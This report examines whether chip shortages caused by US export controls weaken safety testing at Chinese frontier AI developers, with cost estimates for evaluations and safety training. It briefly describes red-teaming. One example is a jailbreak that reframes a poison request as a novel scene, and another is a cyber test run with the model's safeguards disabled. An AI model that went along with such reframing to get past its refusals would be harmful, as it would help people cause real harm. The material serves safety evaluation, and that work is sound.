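# Compute Scarcity and Safety Practice at Chinese Frontier AI Developers

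## The question, the companies and the basic terms

China's leading AI developers build models close in ability to the best American ones, but with far fewer advanced chips. The main reason for the shortage is US export controls, which restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) dates these controls to October 2022. The shortage affects what the companies can build. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that Yan Junjie, the founder of the developer MiniMax, gave his newly released model 50 points out of 100 in December 2026 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint in building it.

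Yan was talking about how capable the model is. A separate, harder question is whether the chip shortage also weakens safety practice at Chinese developers. Safety practice here means the testing, safeguards, staffing, governance and disclosure that a developer uses to limit harm from its models.

White, a Linux Foundation executive, visited most of the leading Chinese labs in late April 2026 and gives an early account of them in *Eight Days in China*. White found safety researchers at most of the labs and thought their work genuine, but described safety as "present, not dominant". Conversations were mostly about content moderation, regulatory compliance and misuse, and seldom about the long-term risks that occupy some American labs. White suggests that this reflects different institutional priorities, different pressure from regulators, and perhaps a habit of dealing with problems after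 they appear, but does not list chips as a reason. This is one visitor's impression from friendly meals and office visits, so it is limited evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that hardware explains the place of safety at these labs.

### Three readings of "less safety work"

A developer can do less safety work in absolute terms, give safety a smaller share of its resources, or get a worse result from each unit of resources it uses. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a company, Northern, has 1,000 units of computing power a year and uses 50 of them for safety testing, which finds 200 serious faults in its models. Its rival, Southern, has only 100 units. Southern's year might go in any of three ways.

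| | Total units | Units spent on safety | Share | Faults found | Faults found per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 200 | 4 |
| Southern, case A | 100 | 5 | 5% | 20 | 4 |
| Southern, case B | 100 | 2 | 2% | 8 | 4 |
| Southern, case C | 100 | 5 | 5% | 10 | 2 |

In case A, Southern is, for its size, as careful as Northern. It does a tenth as much testing because it does a tenth as much of everything. That may not reassure the public much, because if Southern's model is as capable as Northern's and has as many faults, it still contains 180 faults that Northern would have found.

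In case B, Southern's managers also respond to the shortage of chips by giving safety a smaller share of them. In case C, they keep the share at 5%, but testing finds half as many faults per unit, perhaps because the testing tools run badly on the chips Southern can get, or because its testers have less experience. The number of faults found per unit could also rise, since people who are short of something often learn to use it well.

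Testing the "because" in the question means asking what Southern would do with Northern's chips. In case B, if Southern had 1,000 units and still spent 2% on safety, it would spend 20 units. The shortage would then account for the gap between 2 units and 20, and something else, such as priorities or regulation, would account for the gap between 20 and Northern's 50. If Southern's share rose to 5% once chips were plentiful, the shortage would account for the whole gap between 2 and 50.

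Some tests also need about the same amount of compute whoever runs them. A set of tests that needs 10 units takes 1% of Northern's compute and 10% of Southern's. If devotion to safety is measured by share of compute, Southern would have to be more devoted than Northern to test its models equally well.

### The five developers

Most of the evidence concerns five frontier developers, meaning developers whose best models are at or near the most capable in the world. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax are start-ups, although the last two trade on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Qwen is a team inside the technology giant Alibaba.

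DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a quantitative trading fund, and has offices in Beijing and Hangzhou. White put its staff at around 300 in April 2026, far fewer than at the other labs. In June the company said it would at least double the size of every department, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026). Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, still holds about 67% of the company after an autumn funding round that valued it at about 615.5 billion yuan (roughly $92 billion), according to *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home). Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* lists Tencent, the battery maker CATL and China Mobile among the outside investors. DeepSeek released its large V4 Pro model in April 2026 and the smaller V4.1-Flash in September.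 An update to V4.1-Flash on 17 October was aimed at completing whole software projects, according to 宋's *DeepSeek 完成史上最大规模融资* (2026).

Qwen is the model family of Alibaba Cloud, the cloud-computing arm of the e-commerce group Alibaba. According to White, Alibaba had released nearly 400 Qwen models for download by April 2026, and the Qwen app had 203 million monthly users. The current top model is Qwen4-Max. *MiniMax Shares Soar 42% as Its M4 Model Runs on Huawei Chips* (Faisal, 2026) places it among the leading Chinese models, citing a note from the investment bank Jefferies.

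Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Yang Zhilin, a former researcher at Meta and Google, founded it with two colleagues in 2023. The company is still private. A recent funding round valued it at about $50 billion, and it reportedly plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027, according to *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026). Its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October 2026. At the time, the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its index of general ability, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). That was two points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and three below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

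Z.ai, still widely known as Zhipu, was spun out of Tsinghua University in 2019 and makes the GLM models. It has been on the US entity list, a trade blacklist, since January 2025, and its shares began trading in Hong Kong in January 2026. The company had about 488 million shares at the end of November, according to its monthly exchange filing, Z.AI Co., Ltd.'s *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026). Those shares would be worth about HK$171 billion ($22 billion) at the price of HK$350.4 given in 每日经济新闻's *港股国产大模型双雄联袂走强 智谱、MINIMAX-W盘中均大涨超18%* (2026), a market report of 27 November. The newest model, GLM-5.4, has been available to subscribers to the company's coding service since 23 November, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026).

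MiniMax makes language models and video-generation models. Computer-vision researchers from the Chinese company SenseTime founded it in 2021 with backing from Alibaba, Tencent and others, and it too listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. On 3 December it released M4, the model Yan gave 50 points. *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4* (刘, 2026) puts the company's market value that day at HK$46.7 billion, about $6 billion. MiniMax subtitled its announcement of M4 "The Intelligence Frontier Under Compute Constraints".

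The distinction between start-ups and giants matters because Alibaba owns a cloud business and a chip-design division, T-Head, as well as the Qwen team, while none of the start-ups has comparable sister businesses. The two groups are still connected, since Alibaba is an investor in MiniMax, which trained M4 partly on T-Head's chips. A developer can also be short of chips without being short of money. DeepSeek raised an estimated 150 billion yuan or more in about half a year, so from mid-2026 a lack of cash would be a poor explanation for any safety work it leaves undone.

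### Compute, open weights and safeguards

Compute is computing power, mostly from specialised chips, and developers use it in three ways. Training compute is used to make the model. Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro by further training its existing model, Kimi K3, with what its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls "substantially larger post-training compute". Research compute is used for experiments, many of which never reach a product. White heard of two teams at one company that worked on the same problem, hid their results from each other and raced to have better numbers at the next internal demonstration. The losing team's experiments all used research compute. Serving compute is used to answer users' requests. According to White, Moonshot's serving system handles 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day.

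Safety work can draw on all three kinds of compute. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests takes training compute, testing attacks on it before release takes research compute, and screening live conversations takes serving compute. A developer with enough chips to train a model but too few to serve its users might therefore test the model thoroughly before release but screen very few conversations.

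An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download, run and modify its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro open-weight by putting its parameters on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Before that, people outside the company could use the model only through Moonshot's own services. White found that every lab on the tour releases its models openly by default, although many offer their most capable systems only through a paid service.

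This report often refers to two kinds of testing. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully so that they find its faults before others do. A tester might ask for instructions to make a poison, get a refusal, and then ask for a scene in a novel in which a chemist explains the method to a pupil. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could give real help with serious harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, or act outside human control. For example, testers can place a model in a simulated company network and record how much of a break-in it completes without assistance. The two kinds of testing can give opposite results for the same model. A weak model may comply with every harmful request and still be of no use to a criminal. Refusing nearly everything doesn't make a strong model safe either, because it may be very dangerous if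 someone gets past its refusals.

Safeguards also come in two kinds. A model-level safeguard is a protection trained into the model itself. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A limit of this kind remains in the parameters when someone downloads them, though that person can try to train it away. A system-level safeguard is a protection that whoever runs the model adds around it. For example, a company that offers a chatbot might have a second, smaller model read each request and block those that ask for malware. This filter uses serving compute on every request, and it protects only the company's own service, because people who download the model can run it without the filter.

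### Why spending has to be inferred

No developer is known to publish a full safety budget, in money, in chips or in staff time. Even one that wanted to would have trouble drawing the line. A single training run can teach a model both to write better code and to refuse to write malware, and nobody can say exactly which part of the bill belongs to safety. Content moderation raises the same difficulty, since Chinese law requires much of it and a developer would pay for it whatever its views on AI risk. Outsiders therefore work from indirect evidence, of which there are eight main kinds:

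- measurements of the chip shortage, which set an upper limit on what a developer could spend on anything
- estimates of what particular tests and safeguards cost, and so of whether a shortage would make them unaffordable
- outside tests of released models, which measure the result of safety work but not the effort behind it
- the safety documents that developers publish, which may leave out work done in private or promise work that nobody does
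- scorecards in which experts grade the developers, often on the strength of those same documents
- data on safety staff, probably the nearest thing to a direct measure of effort
- training experiments, which can show whether cheaper ways of building a model weaken its safeguards
- comparisons between companies with more and fewer chips, and of one company before and after its supply changed, which come closest to testing whether the shortage is the cause

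## How short of computing power the Chinese developers are

A Chinese developer can buy the American chips that US rules allow, buy Chinese chips, buy smuggled chips, or rent time on chips in another country. The US government has opened and closed these routes several times since October 2022, so the size of the shortage varies by date and by company.

### The export controls from 2022 to 2026

The first controls, in October 2022, required exporters to get a licence to sell high-end AI chips to anyone in China. Nvidia, the American company whose chips most developers prefer for training, then sold two weaker versions there, the A800 and H800. A year later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, issued new rules to close such loopholes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced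 chips*. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the think tank CSIS, estimates that Nvidia sold about 790,000 of the two chips before the new rules banned them.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was even weaker. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for it too, and Chinese orders froze. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang lobbied President Trump in person and warned of a $5.5 billion loss. In July Nvidia announced that it would get licences to resume sales.

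The Bureau of Industry and Security loosened the policy further in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. This made it possible to export the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to China legally. Among other conditions listed in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what customers in the United States receive, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (September 2026) reports that H200 shipments began in August.

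Chinese developers could still rent computing power throughout this period, because the controls covered the shipment of chips and not their use over the internet. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that sells Chinese customers computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. US authorities are investigating whether it also sent Nvidia chips into China. In May 2026 the Bureau reminded exporters that they need a licence to ship advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries, a requirement that Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* (2026) traces to November 2023. Despite this requirement, a Chinese company could still rent from a data centre that somebody else owned.

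The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, targets that practice. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will supply "a significant volume of computing power" to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The Bureau will review applications case by case. The rule also now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

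Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of "total processing performance", at one data centre or across several that work as one. The measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it counts as about 15,800 units. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

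### How large the gap is

The best comparison between individual developers is in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI companies. Epoch found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. At least one of the two Chinese companies must therefore have spent less than a twentieth of what Anthropic spent, which is a bigger gap than the tenfold one between Northern and Southern in the invented example.

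MiniMax and Zhipu had to disclose their accounts to list in Hong Kong, so their figures in the ratio probably come from filings. Anthropic's figure is an estimate, because the company was private when Epoch published the comparison. Spending is also an imperfect measure of computing power. A company that pays a smuggler's markup gets less computing per dollar, which would make the true gap larger, while cheap Chinese chips would make it smaller. Epoch tentatively guesses that the overall gap has not changed much over time, but says it has too little data on total compute budgets to be sure.

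Figures for single models are rougher. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train R1, the reasoning model that shook stock markets in early 2025. Its figure for OpenAI's comparable o1 is ten times as high, but it calls that figure a "speculative guesstimate". The November rule still allows a Chinese company to rent about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their peak speed, these chips would need about five months to do the arithmetic for R1. The company could run plenty of experiments on them, but it would struggle to train a 2026 flagship model in a useful time.

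Rhodium Group compares investment in China and the United States as a whole. It surveyed 13 Chinese companies, including cloud providers, telecom operators, data-centre operators and the developers Zhipu and MiniMax, and expects their spending on AI infrastructure to double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion). It puts US data-centre investment at around $800 billion, so China's buildout is about 15–20% of the American one. Most of this is projected from the companies' own spending plans. The firmest figure is the 208 billion yuan that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together reported investing in the first half of 2026, which was more than observers had expected at the start of the year. These investment figures also cover buildings and power supply, and they measure the computing power a country adds in a year rather than its total.

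CSIS counted chips instead, and projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. The Chinese total consists mostly of Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market (2.69 million) and Huawei's Ascend chips (1.9 million). It may be too high because it includes projected deliveries of the H20, which Washington froze for about three months that year, or too low because it leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The count also doesn't adjust for differences in chip performance. If the average chip in China had a third of the computing power of the average chip in the United States, a three-to-one gap in chips would be a nine-to-one gap in computing power.

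Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites a much starker estimate, that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry.

| Comparison | Gap | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and MiniMax plus Zhipu, 2025 (Epoch AI) | over 10 to 1 | spending on compute | estimate for Anthropic, probably filings for the other two |
| US and China, 2026 (Rhodium Group) | 5–7 to 1 | new investment | company plans and projections |
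| US and China, end of 2025 (CSIS) | 3 to 1 | number of chips | projection from shipment data |
| OpenAI and all of China, 2026 (Understanding AI) | about 1 to 1 | compute | a single outside estimate |

These figures conflict less than they seem to, because it's hard to tell from a national total how much computing power any one developer can use. Blablová and Rahman point out that dozens of Chinese developers share the country's supply. CSIS draws the opposite lesson from this, arguing that China already has enough chips to match the largest American training cluster of the time, about 100,000 chips, if it gathers them in one place for one developer. That would leave the other developers with fewer chips than before. The company figures matter most for safety practice, because each developer has to test and protect its own models with the chips it has. Epoch's ratio is the best of these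 figures, but it covers only two of the five developers, and neither is the best supplied.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Estimates of smuggling have grown sharply. Blablová and Rahman estimated that tens of thousands of high-performance Nvidia chips probably reached China illegally in 2024, compared with roughly a million that arrived legally. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. An Nvidia B200 alone draws 1,000 watts, so 1.5 gigawatts could run at most 1.5 million of them, and fewer if that figure includes power for cooling and networking. Even half that number would far exceed Blablová and Rahman's estimate.

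Nanos and his co-authors work at SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip supply chain and sells the results. Much of their evidence is private, but they also use public trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records the country it ships to, while China records the country where the goods were made, so when a server travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and on to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan.

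The customs category also covers ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China, so indirect shipments are not necessarily contraband. Nanos and colleagues therefore look at prices. Servers that reach China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which they think only AI hardware can explain, and the average jumped in 2026. They estimate that this trade is worth $11 billion or more in 2026, which would be about 8% of the AI investment Rhodium expects in China that year. The prices are good evidence that AI servers are arriving in large numbers, but they can't confirm the 1.5-gigawatt figure or show which companies end up with the chips.

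Rented chips are even harder to count. CSIS excluded them, and trade statistics miss them because they never enter China. Nanos and colleagues add that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Some individual arrangements have been reported. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), for example, mentions a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Any comparison that leaves out rented chips understates how much computing power Chinese developers had before November 2026, perhaps by a lot.

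### What people at the labs say

Justin Lin (Lin Junyang) spoke about the shortage as Qwen's technical lead at a Beijing conference in January 2026. In the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Lin guessed that US compute exceeds China's by ten to a hundred times, a range too wide to treat as a measurement. More usefully, Lin said that American companies put a huge amount of compute into research for the next generation of models, whereas at Qwen "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute".

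Lin also said that in its early days Qwen built a 1.8-billion-parameter model because it lacked the resources to run every experiment on the 7-billion-parameter version. The team tried ideas out on the small model first.

Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, toured Chinese labs in spring 2026 and describes the visits in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*. He found the labs desperate for Nvidia chips to train on and wrote that "everyone is limited in progress by not having more of it". The labs he thanks by name include Moonshot, Zhipu and Qwen but not DeepSeek or MiniMax, so "everyone" may not cover all five developers. White toured the labs at about the same time, and the two may have heard many of the same things from the same hosts.

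People at Chinese labs also have a motive to stress the shortage, since they want the export controls lifted. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of the July AI conference in Shanghai, names export controls and trade blacklists as the main grievance there. But it describes the shortage more mildly than Lambert does, as "a managed condition rather than a crisis". The labs still want more high-end chips but have reorganised their work around the lack of them. Their staff also spend engineering time adapting models to Chinese chips, which a count of chips or dollars doesn't include.

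### The Kimi K3 launch

In mid-July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. On Sunday 19 July it stopped taking new subscriptions, saying that demand over the previous 48 hours had come close to the limits of its capacity. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions after 48-hour requested visit surge* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) also quotes Moonshot's promise to devote all available computing resources to existing subscribers. The company planned to reopen subscriptions in batches as it added capacity.

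Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, links the pause to the export controls and reports that many users found K3 noticeably slower than the top American models. Slow answers could result from a shortage of compute for serving users, or from a very large model, which does more arithmetic for each word.

Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, was more cautious in AsiaOne's *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026). Su agreed that Moonshot did not have enough chips for the surge, but thought the main reason was more likely that the company had not foreseen how popular K3 would be. New models often strain their makers' systems. If so, a company with unrestricted access to chips might also have run out, though it could probably have added capacity faster. The episode is good evidence that Moonshot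 had no large reserve of serving compute in July 2026, but weaker evidence that export controls were the reason.

### Which companies are short, and of what

Alibaba is the best supplied of the five developers. Rhodium contrasts it with Tencent, whose investment drifted down in 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips, whereas Alibaba could turn to its own chip designs and to overseas data centres. The big companies also had a head start. CSIS lists Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as confirmed buyers of the A800 and H800 before the 2023 ban. The start-ups Zhipu and MiniMax get much of their computing from the large cloud companies, which have their own models to train and serve. Yet even Alibaba's Qwen team described most of its compute as already committed to delivery.

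Z.ai probably cannot rent licensed H200s from a Chinese cloud company, though its rivals can. It is on the US entity list, and the conditions for H200 exports require buyers to keep certain blacklisted parties from using the chips remotely.

The shortage is also worse for training than for serving, because Chinese chips are a better substitute in serving. To train a large model, thousands of chips must exchange results constantly for weeks, and one slow connection or crash can hold up all of them. Serving consists of many separate requests that smaller groups of chips can handle. According to Blablová and Rahman, Huawei's Ascend 910C had about a third of the computing speed of Nvidia's B200 in 2025, and developers complained that Huawei's software was unstable and poorly documented. Many Chinese teams therefore kept their Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for serving. A year later,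 people at the labs told Lambert that Huawei's chips were good for serving but that they wanted Nvidia's for training.

A developer could thus have fairly good access to serving compute and still be badly short of the chips it needs to build its next model. Research compute is probably the most likely of the three kinds to be cut in a shortage, because customers notice at once when a service fails and a flagship model has a release date, whereas experiments can wait. Experiments are also a large expense, and Epoch found that MiniMax and Zhipu spent much more on them than on their models' final training runs. Safety tests before a release would have to compete with those experiments for chips.

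The November rule will mostly affect training. According to people familiar with Moonshot's plans, cited by The Business Times, the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. If training time depended only on chips, a doubled interval would mean that about half of Moonshot's training compute is abroad. This is a rough guess because other things also affect release dates, but it suggests that rented chips are a large part of the company's supply. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed that date, partly because American companies have made distillation harder. One of the sources said the computing restrictions could now delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

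Both forecasts come from anonymous sources, and Moonshot's assumes a complete loss of access, which may not happen if the Bureau grants licences. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has already told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

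## What safety work costs, and whether a shortage would squeeze it

Safety tests run on the same chips as research experiments, which are probably the easiest thing to postpone in a shortage. The scarcity argument starts from this overlap and blames the chip shortage for weak safety practice. It has four steps:

1. Safety work uses chips.
2. Chinese developers have too few chips for everything they want to do, so managers ration them.
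3. Managers first cut the work that brings in no users and makes the model no more capable.
4. Safety work does neither, so managers cut it.

The argument also needs an assumption that people often leave out, which is that managers would restore the work if they had more chips.

The fourth step isn't true of all safety work. A Chinese company can't offer a chatbot to the public without meeting the government's content rules, so the testing those rules require does bring in users. Business customers may also refuse to buy an agent that strangers can hijack. The argument fits voluntary work best, such as dangerous-capability evaluations and research on keeping AI under human control.

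### Who makes the argument about China, and who disputes it

Several people at the July 2026 AI conference in Shanghai told Alvin Wang Graylin, a contributor to Asia Society's account of the event, that US chip restrictions leave labs with fewer resources for testing. They said that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let China have more computing power, because "resource-constrained labs are more likely to cut corners". Graylin doesn't name these people or give an example of a test that a lab dropped. They also share the labs' interest in getting the controls lifted.

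Graylin's own observations partly count against this. He observes that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority, and that the risk of losing control of AI is largely absent from their plans. A lab that doesn't take that risk seriously probably wouldn't test for it even if it had ten times as many chips.

Critics dispute different steps of the scarcity argument. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese computing power, but describes the labs as "adapting around hardware constraints rather than being inhibited by them". Its example, DeepSeek's competitive models, is evidence about capability rather than safety work. A lab could adapt to a shortage by doing less work that doesn't show up in benchmark scores, including safety work, so this objection doesn't refute most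 of the scarcity argument.

There is also good evidence that Chinese companies have rationed compute, at least for serving users. Fortune (2024) relayed a report that Chinese technology companies were limiting use of their AI services because they lacked chips. The video platform Kuaishou, for instance, restricted how many people could try its video generator Kling. Moonshot's pause in new subscriptions two years later looks similar.

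A separate Asia Society article, which favours tighter controls, is relevant to the unstated assumption. It says that giving Chinese labs more compute "only strengthens their capacity to train and run inference". If that is right, none of the extra chips would go to safety. But the article is about commercial competition, and the sentence is an assertion, not a finding about anyone's safety budget.

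Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster who spent two weeks in China in July 2026, offers other explanations in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. Labenz had the impression that the big technology companies do more safety work than the start-ups, and wondered whether they have more to lose by angering the government or simply "have the luxury of paying for it". The start-ups are racing to catch up, and some seem to assume that if models of a given ability were dangerous, the American labs that reached that level first would already have found out. Only the "luxury" explanation resembles the scarcity argument, and it could as easily be about money as about chips.

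Another argument that blames US policy, but doesn't depend on a shortage, is that Americans who present export controls as a safety measure damage the cause of AI safety in China and elsewhere. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* attributes this view to the writer Zilan Qian and argues against it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly says that US–China competition has held up an international safety framework. In both cases the harm comes through lost trust and cooperation, so it could happen to a lab with all the chips it wanted. More chips would help only if they came with better relations.

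### What tests and safety training cost

The most useful recent prices come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On 1 December 2026, it published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the designers planted no weakness for the models to find, and that the testers switched off the models' cyber safeguards to see what the models could do without them.

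*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. The older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price come to about $2,000, which any of the five Chinese developers could afford.

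These prices cover only the use of the model. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps also took five months to design, build and secure the network.

AISI has also run a set of shorter cyber tests on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and other models. The set has 70 tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. If every attempt reached the limit, the set would use 875 million tokens, or about 13 minutes of traffic at the 100 billion tokens a day that White reported for Moonshot. The comparison is crude because a token takes more compute on some models than on others, but even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to about two hours.

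Some agent tests cost much more. R&D World reports that GPT-6 Astra's standard run on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, cost $26,098. Another run cost $18,817 using software that helped the model manage its context. ARC-AGI-3 measures ability, not safety, but a dangerous-capability evaluation that ran an agent for as long would presumably cost about as much.

Automated red-teaming takes little compute by comparison. A program that sent a model 100,000 attacks, with 5,000 tokens per conversation, would use 500 million tokens, fewer than AISI's short cyber tests used. The larger expense is likely to be paying people to invent new attacks and judge which answers are dangerous.

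Safety training has no separate bill, but a rough calculation is possible. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, which means training another model on R1's outputs. Suppose DeepSeek had used the same number of tokens to teach R1 itself to refuse harmful requests. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

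6 × 37 billion × 4 billion ≈ 9 × 10²⁰ operations

Epoch estimates that all of R1's training took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the safety training would account for about 0.02% of it. Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and a grader scores them, could take several times as much compute, since the model has to generate the answers. Even with ten times the compute, the share would be only 0.2%.

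Scott Alexander reaches a similar conclusion from yearly budgets in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He estimates that METR spends about $5 million a year and Apollo Research about $15 million. Both are non-profits that test AI models. He allows $25 million for a large company to do the same work at higher salaries. He guesses that training GPT-6 would cost $25–75 billion, so testing would add at most a thousandth to that cost.

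People at AI labs told Alexander that the true figure was about ten times higher, or 1% of training costs, and that most of it came from complexity, personnel and delay. If they are right, a budget that counts only chips leaves out most of the cost.

Alexander's essay is about whether safety laws would slow American companies down, and its figures don't apply directly to Chinese companies. The same tests take a larger share of a smaller budget, as with Northern and Southern. Tests costing $25 million would be 1% of a $2.5 billion training bill but 10% of a $250 million one.

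### A worked budget for one release

The same effect appears when the budget is in chips. Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips and releases a flagship model every 26 weeks. If a chip-week is one chip working for one week, the developer has 20,000 × 26 = 520,000 chip-weeks per release cycle. Setting aside 500 chips for a week of safety tests before the release uses about 0.1% of that total.

This allowance is fairly generous. Running 500 chips for a week provides 84,000 chip-hours, which would cost $168,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That would pay for 1,000 runs of the Zero Energy test at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price.

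One week of tests may still be too little. Agents don't behave the same way every time, so testers have to repeat long tasks to find out how often something goes wrong. They may also want to test several versions of a model, such as before and after safety training and again after each fix. Agents often get further when they can use more tokens, so a tester who sets a low token limit to save compute may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless. The last column of the table therefore allows for ten times as much testing.

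| Chips in the fleet | Chip-weeks in 26 weeks | Share for 500 chip-weeks of tests | Share for 5,000 chip-weeks of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2,600,000 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 20,000 | 520,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 5,000 | 130,000 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 760 | 19,760 | 2.5% | 25% |

The fleet sizes are illustrative, but two are close to real figures. The largest American training cluster had about 100,000 chips when CSIS made its comparison, and 760 is roughly the number of H100s a Chinese company can still rent from one data centre under the November rule.

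A company with only 760 chips could truthfully say it lacks the compute for thorough testing. The five developers probably all have many more, because they train flagship models and serve them to large numbers of users. With 5,000 chips, a basic round of tests takes less than half a percent of the cycle's compute, and with 20,000, even the extensive version takes 1%. Total compute is therefore a poor excuse for doing no testing, though a company with 5,000 chips might reasonably hesitate to run the extensive version.

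### Why cheap work can still lose out

Measuring a safety team's request as a share of the whole fleet can be misleading, because most of the fleet is already in use, as Justin Lin said of Qwen's. Suppose that delivery and the main training run occupy 90% of the 20,000 chips. That leaves 2,000 for everything else, so a safety team that asks for 500 wants a quarter of the free chips that week. If it gets them, some experiments that might improve the next model will have to wait.

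Time before a release is even scarcer. The week of testing uses 0.1% of the cycle's compute but 4% of its time. If the testers find a fault, engineers have to fix it and the testers have to check the fix. Three one-week rounds would take 12% of the time but only 0.3% of the compute.

A company with plenty of chips can shorten the wait. If the tasks can run side by side, the 500 chip-weeks of tests would take one day on 3,500 chips. That is 18% of a 20,000-chip fleet, which a manager might agree to set aside for a day, but 70% of a 5,000-chip fleet. A company with 760 chips would need all of them for more than four and a half days. So a shortage of chips can turn a small computing job into a delay, and managers are more likely to object to the delay than to the amount of computing.

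However, more chips don't remove every delay. OpenAI requires an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a new model behaves as its developers intend, before its own staff may use the model. People inside and outside the company also look for jailbreaks, and OpenAI fixes what they find and tests later versions against the old attacks. These steps take time even though OpenAI has far more compute than any of the Chinese start-ups. A rushed release is therefore evidence for the scarcity argument only if more chips would have sped up the tests.

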